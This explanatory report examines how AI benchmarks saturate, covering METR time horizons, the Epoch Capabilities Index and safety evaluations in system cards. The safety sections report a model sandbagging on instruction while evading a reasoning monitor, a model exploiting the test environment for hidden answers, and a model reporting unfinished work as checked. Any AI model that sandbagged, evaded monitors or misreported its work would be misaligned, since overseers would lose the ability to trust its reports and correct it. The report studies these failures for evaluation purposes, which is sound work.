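| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |

Another 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures all failed. So Astra could solve two of the problems reliably and three some of the time, while most of the rest seem well beyond it at these budgets. A successor that solved all five every time would score 7%, which would barely show on the chart even though it would be a considerable improvement for a mathematician who wanted those results.

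The two tests also require different skills. Tier 4 problems require an answer that a program can check, while an Erdős solution must be a complete formal proof. Epoch AI mentions an AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. A later formal version ran to 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. Some of the zeros on the Erdős test may therefore come from models that could find an argument but not formalise it.

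A small test between the two levels already exists. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, and thirty experts graded the proofs, which did not have to be formal. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for a total of $36. A score of 70% is in the range where a test is most informative, but with only ten problems the 95% interval runs from 40% to 89%.

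Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the results page for the Erdős benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. These were not attempts under the benchmark's rules, so the 17 solved problems do not mean that any model would score 25%.

Future models may train on the published solutions, so Epoch plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This keeps models from scoring by recalling solutions, but it also removes the solved problems that link their scores to those of earlier models. Both problems that Astra solved in the official run are among the 17 that would be left out, so it would score 0% on the remaining 51, the same as the four other models.

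### One capability or several?

All these calculations assume that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but they assumed it to see whether the simplest approach would give sensible results, and it mostly did.

Its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found two main dimensions. The first resembles general capability, and the second, nicknamed "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

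Lee's breakdown shows the same division among newer models. Astra's ECI is 170 on mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering. A mathematics score of 170 means that Astra does as well on those benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall ECI of 170. The 6-point gap between Astra's two scores corresponds to about five months of progress. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 on software engineering, 3 points above Astra, even though Astra's overall ECI is 2 points higher.

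Which model ranks higher overall depends partly on which benchmarks Epoch includes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information about any model.

Saturation can also make a model's overall estimate depend mainly on fields with harder tests. Once a model reaches the flat top of the curve on most mathematics tests, for example, further improvement in mathematics hardly changes the estimate. Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems both fall outside the range that Epoch requires for a score in a single field, so its 170 in mathematics relies on at least two other tests.

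A single number is more clearly inadequate for safety. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave 192 language models more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's standing on each benchmark and found that the results formed three groups, which they interpreted as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. Together, the three explained 77% of the variation between models.

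HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which score models on refusing harmful requests, ranked the models in nearly the same order. Models that did well on these two tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which scores them on answering harmless requests. Averaging all three would count strictness twice and then partly cancel it. A scale like the ECI could not fit all three either, because its slopes are always positive, so higher capability must mean a higher expected score on every benchmark.

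This is only indirect evidence about capability, because how readily a model refuses reflects behaviour more than skill. A model can easily refuse too readily, a problem with no equivalent in a skill like mathematics. Ho and colleagues' fit suggests that skills rise together much more consistently.

Even so, two models at the same point on a scale can get different results on many questions. Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models whose estimated abilities were too similar to distinguish with a 40-question test. In half of these pairs, the two models got different results on at least 1,052 questions in the full set, or about a fifth of the total.

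## What happened when METR's tests ran out of hard tasks?

An Epoch Capabilities Index score ranks a model but doesn't show what work it can do. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests how much AI models can do on their own, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. METR calls the result a time horizon, and its unit needs no explanation. METR's chart of time horizons hit a ceiling in 2026, even though a length of time has no maximum, because METR had too few tasks that the best models usually failed.

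### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals to do its tasks and times them, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the models. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the length is two hours. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.

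METR doesn't count unsuccessful human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. If someone gives up after ten hours, that attempt is a censored observation, showing only that the task takes longer than ten hours. METR acknowledges that including these attempts would raise its estimates, but it excludes them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

Next, each model attempts every task about six times. METR's staff check for cheating, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. A computer then fits an S-curve to the results:

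chance of success = sigmoid(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, while h and β are two numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-curve as in earlier sections, with ln h as the model's capability and ln t as the task's difficulty. It also gives a horizon for any other success rate p:

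horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

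### Where the curve runs past the tasks

None of METR's tasks took longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of any model in March 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and the same analysis implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two horizons determine the whole curve of the model's success rate against task length.

| Length of task | Chance of success for Opus 4.6, from the fitted curve |
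|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 46% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The curve falls only ten points between 8 and 16 hours, so a small change in the success rate moves the 50% crossing a long way. If Opus 4.6 did five points better on long tasks, its horizon would be about 17 hours instead of 12. If it did 20 points better, the horizon would be about 50 hours, far beyond the longest task.

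Once a model passes more than half of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon is longer than any task in the data. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of 30-hour tasks. Its horizon is 45 hours if the curve's steepness, β, is 1 and 83 hours if β is 0.4. Shorter tasks can be used to estimate β, but applying that estimate here assumes that the curve keeps the same shape beyond 30 hours.

### From January to May 2026

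METR had anticipated the problem. In January it released a larger suite, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that were eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The extra tasks reduced the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the lengths of the others. It also said the new suite still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

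The new tasks also made progress look faster. Since 2023, the longest horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. Horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. As with the repaired benchmarks, mixing old and new figures would give a misleading trend.

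The enlarged suite was nearly saturated again within weeks. METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February. In March it corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons by as much as a quarter. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the corrected estimate as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task.

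The interval is wide because it depends on the few long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed. To calculate it, METR randomly draws a new collection from its existing tasks and attempts, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. When a draw misses several of those failed tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a much longer task length.

The measurement was still informative. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally but already considered that forecast much too low. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that the chart might soon be obsolete.

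On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated the model's horizon as "at least" 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. The chart now carried a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

"At least 16 hours" is a censored observation, like "100 or more" on a test with a maximum of 100. A trend fit should treat it as a lower limit, because entering exactly 16 would make progress look slower than it was. Allowing for chance, the data support a lower limit of only 8.5 hours at the usual confidence level, because that is where the interval starts. The intervals for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 overlap almost completely, although METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than they look from the separate intervals, because models tend to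 pass and fail the same tasks.

Longer tasks would help only briefly. If horizons double every 131 days, tasks twice as long would extend the chart by a little over four months. Timing them also takes a lot of skilled work, because METR typically gets about four human attempts per task. One 40-hour task would take about 160 hours, and some of those attempts will fail.

### How much the analysis matters near the limit

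METR's researchers tested how much the estimate for Opus 4.6 depends on choices that another analyst might reasonably make differently. The next table uses the results METR published in March.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
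| Private tasks and correction for errors | 5 h 20 min |

Under the standard method, failures on easy tasks can lengthen a model's estimated horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person a few minutes. A steep curve would make such failures almost impossible, so the fitted curve is shallow and crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR counted every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's results. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

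Other curves handle those failures differently and lower the 50% horizon for recent models by up to 35%. One of them, which gives every model the same slope, predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than any other method METR tried. That is a good reason to prefer its estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes to the published figure.

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research. Opus 4.6 did far better on them than Opus 4.5 had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR's researchers think the high scores are legitimate and Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of work. If so, there is no reason to discard the tasks, but it is striking that so few of them can move the estimate from 7 hours to 12.

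The task lengths are uncertain too. About 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out at the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest recorded lengths will include many that were overestimated by chance. A model that solves those tasks gets credit for longer work than it did.

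To estimate how much errors in the task lengths had raised the horizons, METR added more random error, measured the further rise, and extrapolated back to zero error. Under the standard curve, this lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%. After the correction, four different curves gave similar estimates, from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. The correction relies on extrapolation, and METR could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. But nearly all the alternatives give a lower estimate than the original, so seven or eight hours is probably closer to the truth than 12.

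This bias probably made progress in time horizons look faster than it was, because errors in task length had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Ordinary clipping has the opposite effect, making progress look slower as percentage scores approach the ceiling. At 131 days per doubling, the difference between 7 hours 38 minutes and 12 hours is almost three months of progress.

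All the results in the table still fall within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval already allows for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which METR's researchers consider larger than the uncertainty from the choice of analysis.

### Broken tasks and high success rates

Many employers would want to know how long a task can be for a model to complete it 99% of the time. METR does not publish this figure because it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. The lower-bound formula for perfect scores gives the same number, since 300 successes in a row are enough to show a success rate of at least 99%.

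The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults. If 2% of tasks are broken, even a perfect model succeeds only 98% of the time. Its success curve never reaches 99%, so its 99% horizon is zero, as is every other model's. The effective ceiling on the success rate therefore matters even though the horizon has no maximum.

Lower success rates are affected too. To illustrate, we can assume that the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 is correct for sound tasks and that some share of tasks at every length is impossible.

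| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70 minutes | 12 hours |
| 5% | 43 minutes | 10 hours |
| 10% | 22 minutes | 8 hours |
| 15% | 7 minutes | 7 hours |
| 20% | zero | 5 hours |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is a tenth of what it would otherwise be, while the 50% horizon falls by less than half. Two suites with different shares of impossible tasks can therefore give very different 80% horizons for the same model.

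### Is every doubling the same step?

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The two rises are equal steps in capability only if each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) checked this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula uses a straight line to convert human time into difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve, shared by all the models. They fitted the curve's shape to the data, with the constraint that longer tasks never become easier on average.

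The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the models than a two-minute one. The rise from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR groups similar tasks in its suite into 79 families. To check that the extra flexibility was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian fitted the curves to about four fifths of these families and predicted the results on the rest, repeating this until every family had been left out once. The flexible curve had a lower average error than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from around the time of GPT-4. For some of these models, the new horizon lay outside METR's original 95%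 interval.

For the strongest models, the straight line and the flexible curve nearly coincide, so the flat stretch does not explain the long horizons of 2026. It mainly affects the earlier part of the chart, where some of the rapid growth in horizons from a few minutes to half an hour reflected little growth in capability.

The study also gives good evidence for METR's scale. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After they stretched and shifted these estimates to fit METR's chart, the two sets of numbers almost matched, with an R² of 0.996 for the leading models. METR's horizons track a general measure of ability on its tasks very closely, even where they are less accurate as lengths of time. On software tasks as a whole, human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for AI.

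Human time is a weaker predictor of model success on some other kinds of tasks. METR found little relation between how long a video-understanding task takes a human and whether a model succeeds at it. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it. Price should be a reasonable stand-in for an engineer's hours, and one of the METR researchers who developed the time horizon has said the result is still unexplained.

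Nobody knows how task length converts to difficulty beyond 30 hours. Suppose models keep improving at a steady rate that has so far doubled their horizons every four months. If each further doubling of task length adds half as much difficulty as before, horizons will double every two months, and if it adds twice as much, they will double every eight months. The chart would show a sudden acceleration or slowdown even though the models' rate of improvement had not changed. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the conversion curve alongside the horizons, especially as METR adds longer tasks.

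### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of its chart on 20 November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than those in the old suite, and more open-ended tasks related to AI research.

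The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). The doubling time since 2023 on the January suite was 131 days.

The results do not show that progress has sped up, because both the faster and the slower growth rate would give a time horizon that could be described as a working week. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 46 hours by September, when OpenAI announced Astra. If it doubled every 131 days (about 4.3 months), it would reach 37 hours.

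The longer tasks raised the ceiling but made the scale harder to check, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If METR's estimates for the long tasks are on average twice the true lengths, the horizons of the best models are also about twice as long as they should be, which is equivalent to 3.6 months of progress. An error that grows with task length would also change the doubling time. METR had mentioned this risk when discussing the apparent acceleration of 2025, but expected it to have little effect on the long-run trend because the suite's longest tasks were about 10,000 times as long as its shortest.

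Models did worse on the tasks that call for judgement. In one, they had to design a new AI evaluation for METR, whose staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, but together they suggest that models have improved a lot and still rarely produce a design that METR would use. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

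These tasks have no automatic scoring, so the ceiling depends on the judges. There are also only a few of them, which makes a trend hard to estimate. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects this to remain true for work that is hard to verify. A step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year has no doubling time and can't be placed on the same scale as a rise from 5 hours to 40.

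### Horizons on real work

OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on tasks set by its own employees than on METR's original suite. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, then tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the two companies. According to Faisal, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

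Naam estimated those longer horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index; METR did not measure them. The estimates therefore contain the errors of both scales. The comparison also uses the 80% horizon, which is very sensitive to impossible tasks. A company's employees will sometimes ask for things that nobody could do with the information given. If that happens in 15% of cases, the 80% horizon on a curve like the one for Opus 4.6 would fall by nine tenths, which would account for a large part of a 33-fold gap. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison.

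Bad requests probably don't explain everything. METR chooses tasks that are self-contained and clearly specified, and it has long said that models do worse on messier work. Its human completion times also come from people new to the task, and an employee who knows the project would often be quicker. A request that such an employee can finish in 16 minutes might take a newcomer several hours, so the two kinds of horizon aren't measured on quite the same scale.

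## What can a saturated test tell people who must decide whether a model is safe?

AI developers also use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. The safety policies of OpenAI and of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and require stricter safeguards for any model that has them. Each description acts as a threshold, and the developer has to judge whether a new model has reached it.

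A test is most useful for judging whether a model is safe when the model fails it. Suppose a certain cyberattack requires writing a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. A model that can't write exploits can't carry out the attack, but one that can may still lack other skills the attack needs. Failure can therefore rule a capability out. Once the best models stop failing a test, it can't rule out anything for them.

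### Thresholds below and above the ceiling

Suppose that a test registers capabilities up to 100 and that a developer must add safeguards once a model reaches a certain threshold.

| Score | Threshold at 80 | Threshold at 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | below, no action | below, no action |
| 90 | above, add safeguards | below, no action |
| 100 | above, add safeguards | unknown |

If the threshold is 80, saturation doesn't affect this decision, because the developer has to act however far above 100 the model is. If the threshold is 130, the test can show that weak models are below it but can never show that a model has crossed it. The test stops being useful when models reach 100, which is when the developer starts to need to know whether they have passed 130.

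The score of 100 is still some evidence of higher capability. Suppose the developer had expected a capability of about 90, with a standard deviation of 20. The perfect score then raises the probability that the model is above 130 from 2.3% to 7.4%. As with any perfect score, the updated probability depends heavily on what the developer believed before the test.

Real thresholds are written in words, so someone has to judge where they lie on a test's scale. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Anthropic used to check this with automated research tasks that were much easier than the threshold, so a model that failed them could not have crossed it. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in the system card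 for Claude Mythos Preview, its published report on the model's tests and risks, that the tasks no longer serve this purpose because recent models beat the best human results on nearly all of them.

Some of these tasks have no maximum score, but high scores on them can still be hard to interpret. In one, the model has to make a low-level program run faster. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of human work and gives no equivalent for anything higher. Claude Mythos 5 later reached 431-fold, which is an improvement but gives little idea of how much closer the model came to replacing a research team.

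### When a low score means little

A low score is good evidence that a capability is absent only if the model made a full effort and had a suitable harness. Refusals often make scores misleadingly low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge that rarely appears in print. Astra scored 63.3%, well below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. But it refused to answer many of the questions, and counting refusals as correct raises the score to 90%. A developer that wants to rule out the capability has to use the higher figure.

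The harness can matter as much. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up on the speed-up task with Anthropic's standard harness and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work, so the first result falls short of the eight-hour mark, while the second is far beyond the 40-hour mark.

A model could also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence that it can sandbag, not that it tends to. Still, OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably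 catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

Sometimes the test is at fault. In another OpenAI test, the model is given five candidate proteins and must pick those that bind to a target. Exactly one does, but OpenAI doesn't tell the model how many to pick. Astra scored 0%, compared with 7.6% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone told to pick one candidate could guess at random and be right 20% of the time, so Astra's zero probably has more to do with the unstated number than with a lack of biological knowledge. OpenAI retired the test after finding that some versions of the model had got the number from the name of a setting on the test computer.

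A perfect score has none of these problems, since a model can't get one by deliberately underperforming. But it can come from memorised answers, as the best-known result of this kind partly did.

### Saturated tests in system cards

The system cards for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra name saturated tests in all three of the fields that worry developers most.

| Model | Field | Saturated or nearly so | Evidence used instead |
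|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Cybersecurity | Cybench and nearly all similar tests | Attacks on real software |
| Mythos Preview | Biology | Tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated | Expert ratings, trials with biologists |
| Mythos Preview | AI research | Automated research tasks | Daily use, a staff survey, the trend in capability |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | CVE-Bench and an internal test | Newer benchmarks, attacks on real software |
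| GPT-6 Astra | Biology | Possibly two of four laboratory tests | Laboratory studies, outside testers |
| GPT-6 Astra | AI research | An internal programming test | Newer tasks, including real bugs from OpenAI's experiments |

Cybench consists of exercises that require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran 35 of the exercises, and Mythos Preview solved each one in ten out of ten attempts. Anthropic then stopped using the test, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports results on a newer one, ExploitBench.

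ExploitBench, released in May 2026, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model can earn up to 16 points per flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running any code on the target. Mythos 5 scored 78% in June, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in September, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. The Next Web (2026) reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

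Under the scoring rules OpenAI used, 100% means that Astra ran its own code in at least one of five attempts at each of the 41 cases, not that it exploited all 41 flaws. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI thinks such memories may have inflated the score.

To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a version with flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on it, according to an article on OpenAI's results by the technology company Noze. The drop from 100% may not be due to memory alone, because newer flaws may be harder to exploit and the two figures may not use the same scoring. But the new version can measure improvement again. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

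Saturated cyber tests had caused confusion earlier in the year. Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but according to Epoch AI, some people thought it was hardly better overall, partly because scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, reports a similar contrast. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differed little on short tasks, but on long attack scenarios Astra succeeded 59% of the time and Sol 27%.

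### Proving that a capability is present

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model rated Critical, the company's highest cybersecurity rating, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access. No score on a set of known flaws could establish that, so OpenAI had Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and try to exploit them. OpenAI's experts gave the model a goal and the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, then watched without offering ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser in 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained control of the operating system within 12 hours.

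OpenAI rated Astra Critical. Success on this kind of task can show that a model has a capability, because the task is an example of what the threshold describes. The rating still required some judgement, because the definition refers to many systems and OpenAI describes only two.

In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol, but none of its successful attacks were on fully hardened targets. Irregular worked without public internet access, whereas OpenAI's experts gave Astra the web and up to 64 helper agents. A test with fewer resources can miss a capability, so Astra's failures in Irregular's set-up don't cast doubt on its successes in OpenAI's.

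### Expert ratings and trials

Nobody can test a biological weapon in this way, so Anthropic asks experts instead. More than a dozen of them tried to get help from Mythos Preview with designing, making and spreading a weapon, and rated that help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant it supplied insights few experts could. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4. If a third of the experts had given a 4, Anthropic would have treated that as a sign that the model could help create new kinds of weapon.

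Scores on this scale can still rise, but they depend on what the experts can recognise. Several experts found the model most helpful in the subjects they knew least, and one pointed out that mistakes are also harder to notice there.

Trials measure the help a model gives more directly by comparing what people achieve with different tools. In one trial, biologists without weapons experience had 16 hours to write instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

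| Model available | Participants | Average number of fatal mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 would be notable. People with Mythos Preview did better than the other groups, but their average was still far above that. The results for the other two models show how imprecise such trials are. The group with Opus 4.6 made more mistakes than the group with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its hours over four days instead of three. A good written procedure may also fail when someone who has never done the work tries to follow it.

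A June trial with Mythos 5 worried Anthropic more. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic calls this the strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might substitute for scarce experts. But if all six teams were equally good, the teams without a specialist would take the top two places by chance one time in five. All six teams also used the model, so the trial did not measure the specialists' advantage without it.

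### Staff reports, trends and daily work

Anthropic can ask its own staff how well a model does AI research. Of 18 people surveyed about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its harness. In another survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI.

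Such estimates are hard to interpret. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how much less time a task takes) and value (how much more useful work gets done). If a programmer uses AI to draw twenty charts in the time that one used to take, but only two are worth having, the gain in speed is much larger than the gain in value.

Anthropic also argues that a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up AI progress far less than fourfold, because research needs computing power as well as people. It estimates that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one reported. If the pace grows as a fixed power of productivity, this estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19, so a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only 30%. If the exponent were 0.5, the same gain would double the pace and cross the threshold. The conclusion therefore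 depends heavily on an estimate that nobody outside Anthropic can check.

Another replacement is the trend in Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. With Mythos Preview, the trend became between 1.9 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the analysts placed the bend. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributes the jump to human research. In June, Mythos 5 scored 161, compared with 159 for Mythos Preview, and was about as far above the old trend as its predecessor. Anthropic takes this as evidence that AI isn't speeding up its own development. But the 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157 to 165, and most of the tests in the index are too easy for these models, so the index is poorly suited to detecting an acceleration among the strongest models.

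Outside testers have the same difficulty. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on information from Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* likewise notes that an earlier Anthropic risk report depends substantially on evidence that isn't public.

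Anthropic's main stated reason for its verdict on AI research is that its staff had used Mythos 5 extensively in their daily work and didn't think it was close to replacing them. To support this, Anthropic searched 886 work sessions for failures. In 41 of them the model stated a guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. These are serious faults in a researcher, but Anthropic gives no comparable count for its human staff.

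In Epoch's trial with real work tasks, no model met the standard for an employee, which supports the same conclusion. Such trials reveal weaknesses that benchmarks miss, but they are less useful for ruling out danger, because a model may be too careless for an office job and still be able to break into a well-protected browser.

### Should saturation trigger safeguards by itself?

The argument for caution is that many people could die if a developer leaves safeguards off a dangerous model, whereas some users lose a useful service if it adds them to a harmless one. A developer that can no longer show that a capability is absent should therefore act as though it is present.

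Both companies already do this in biology. Anthropic assumes that each new model can significantly help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, unless there is compelling evidence that it can't. OpenAI gives Astra its second-highest rating in biology as a precaution and says that further laboratory studies might change that rating. Anthropic went further with Fable 5, blocking access to advanced biology research even though it judged the model to be just below its threshold for new kinds of weapon.

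The argument against an automatic rule is that a test can be saturated because it is easy. Models exceeded the human benchmarks on Anthropic's research tasks long before they could replace its researchers. A rule that treated this as crossing the threshold would have imposed the strictest safeguards without evidence of danger. Such a rule would also give developers a reason to avoid easy tests, or to keep tests with so many broken items that no model can saturate them.

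Unnecessary safeguards also harm legitimate users. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model usually answers instead. Anthropic deliberately chose broad filters over precise ones so that it could release the model sooner. As a result, defenders and medical researchers lose some of the model's help, as attackers do.

In the earlier example, a perfect score raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 2.3% to 7.4%. Whether this should change the developer's decision depends on how much the harm would cost compared with safeguards. Suppose that safeguards would prevent the harm completely. If the harm would cost 20 times as much as the safeguards, they are worth adding when the probability is above 5%, so the perfect score justifies them. If it would cost 1,000 times as much, the developer should have added them before running the test.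 If it would cost only five times as much, the perfect score isn't enough to justify them.

Saturation is a good reason to withdraw an exemption that rested on the test, but the next step depends on the other evidence. Anthropic can watch a model attempt AI research and see it fall short. It can't do the same with weapons, so when a biology test saturates, it has much less evidence against the possibility of danger. Evidence can also come from outside the tests. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models acting against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

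### Laws that name benchmarks

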